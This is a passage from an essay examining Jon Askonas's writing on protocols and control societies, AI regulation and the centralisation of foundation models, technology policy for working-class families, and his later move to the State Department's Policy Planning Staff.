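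He uses the example of buying a fountain pen to explain how protocols govern people. While watching *Poirot*, he notices the detective's pen and searches for it on Google. He finds a popular Reddit post with a link to a shop, and when he clicks, Meta's tracking software records his interest. Instagram starts showing him more pens. He follows a few accounts and eventually buys a pen. Enthusiasts, shops and advertisers all had their own incentives, and the protocols connected them without any cartel of pen makers planning it.

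Nobody forced him to buy the pen either, so he can hold only himself responsible. Askonas thinks this is how power works in what the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze called a control society, which steers people through data and choices instead of confining them in institutions. It also explains the sameness, because when everyone can see which design or which shot gets the best results, everyone moves towards it without being ordered to.

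The weak point is his claim that no one decides. Google ranks the search results in the pen example and Meta ranks the posts, and either company could change what he sees tomorrow. Another of his main examples is Jeff Bezos's order, around 2002, that every team at Amazon exchange data only through defined interfaces. Askonas uses it to show how a company came to be shaped like the internet, but it was plainly one man's decision. He recognises that platforms can ban users and that the United States can use the SWIFT banking network against Russia, but he considers such acts rare and ineffectual, and ranking is neither. He is more convincing when he says that nobody is responsible for the whole system, so when it fails people can't find anyone to hold to account and begin to suspect that someone is secretly controlling it.

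Askonas expects the most important conflict in American politics to be between two elites that know how to use protocols: regulators and managers, who work through rules, ratings and standards, and technologists, who work through code. Both sides hope to use large language models. Regulators could automate enforcement and finally keep up with the scale of the internet. Technologists could use the models to connect protocols, which used to require a human programmer, and perhaps to automate much of the managers' work.

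He thinks AI regulation could recentralise the internet if it left one or a few companies in control of the foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other software builds on. Everyone else would have to go through those companies, as researchers once had to go through the mainframe, and the whole system would be easier to control.

The 2023 proposals could have this effect. Askonas and Hammond wrote that only a handful of large companies could afford to develop the most advanced models, and requiring approval for training runs would make it even harder for others to join them. Limits on open release would also remove the most obvious way to use a powerful model without depending on the company that made it. Askonas and Hammond saw part of this danger and intended the public computing cluster partly as a hedge against runaway corporate power, but a government cluster would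 also centralize computing, rather like a mainframe.

In the 2025 essay, Askonas doesn't discuss the earlier proposals. He may have changed his mind about them, or may still think the dangers of vertical development are worth some centralisation. The two pieces are technically compatible, because he warned only about regulation that leads to a monopoly or oligopoly. Anyone who supports both positions would have to explain how to license the biggest models without protecting the companies that already have them.

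### Technology and the family

In *Technology for the American Family*, published in *National Affairs* in 2025, Askonas and Michael Toscano, the director of the Institute for Family Studies, argued that working-class men need steady work to marry and support a family. Truck driving is the most common job for men with a high-school education, so automating it within a few years would, they wrote, destroy millions of families. They suggested slowing the change, and cited the economist David Ricardo's idea of a tax on the new industry that declines over time. They also suggested retraining displaced workers and putting government money into the regions that lost jobs.

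This is a clear departure from 2023, when Askonas and Hammond wanted to exploit AI's productivity gains quickly. Spreading self-driving trucks through the freight industry is horizontal development, which they had treated as low-risk. They had listed bias and fraud among the risks but said little about what happens to a family when a machine takes over the father's job.

Askonas and Toscano also wanted families and towns to have more control over the technology they use. They supported open-source software and right-to-repair laws, and opposed electric-vehicle mandates, partly because manufacturers can alter such cars remotely. They named some machines they liked, including chest freezers, efficient generators and computerised pattern-cutters. This is closer to what Jacobs had asked for than anything in *Why Conservatism Failed*. Their support for open-source software needn't conflict with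 the earlier limits on open AI models, which covered only powerful ones, but they didn't discuss where to draw the line.

Later that month Askonas and four co-authors published *A Future for the Family* in *First Things*, a statement urging conservatives to welcome innovation but oppose technologies that undermine human goods. The Institute for Family Studies announced it on 29 January 2025 as a set of ten principles for lawmakers, meant to bring together the social conservatives and the "tech right" in President Trump's coalition. Christine Rosen, who had sharply attacked *Why Conservatism Failed*, signed the statement.

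FAI's profile of Askonas also lists "Building a Future in the Face of the Apocalypse", which *Comment* published in September 2024, and an October 2024 article in *The Wall Street Journal* about freeing SpaceX from federal red tape.

### The Policy Planning Staff

Askonas then took leave from Catholic University and joined the Policy Planning Staff. The diplomat George Kennan created the office in 1947 at the request of Secretary of State George Marshall. The U.S. State Department describes it as a source of independent analysis on its *Policy Planning Staff* page.

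The work can be modest. In an account for the George C. Marshall Foundation (2026), a former member who served under Secretary Antony Blinken recalled reviewing enormous volumes of paper before it reached the department's leaders, some of it about routine administration. Members also wrote their own notes, which sometimes reflected one person's perspective more than an authoritative recommendation.

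Askonas probably joined after 29 January 2025, when the Institute for Family Studies still listed his posts as Catholic University and FAI. FAI's profile lists him on the staff and as a former senior fellow, but it doesn't give a start date or the subjects he works on, so connecting him with any particular policy would be a guess.

It isn't clear whether he is still there in December 2026. Mike Needham, who became the office's director in September 2025, has since moved to the White House as deputy national security adviser, according to the Latin Times. The author pages at *American Affairs* and *Plough* still list Askonas at Catholic University and FAI, but magazines often leave old biographies up, so this is poor evidence that he has gone back.
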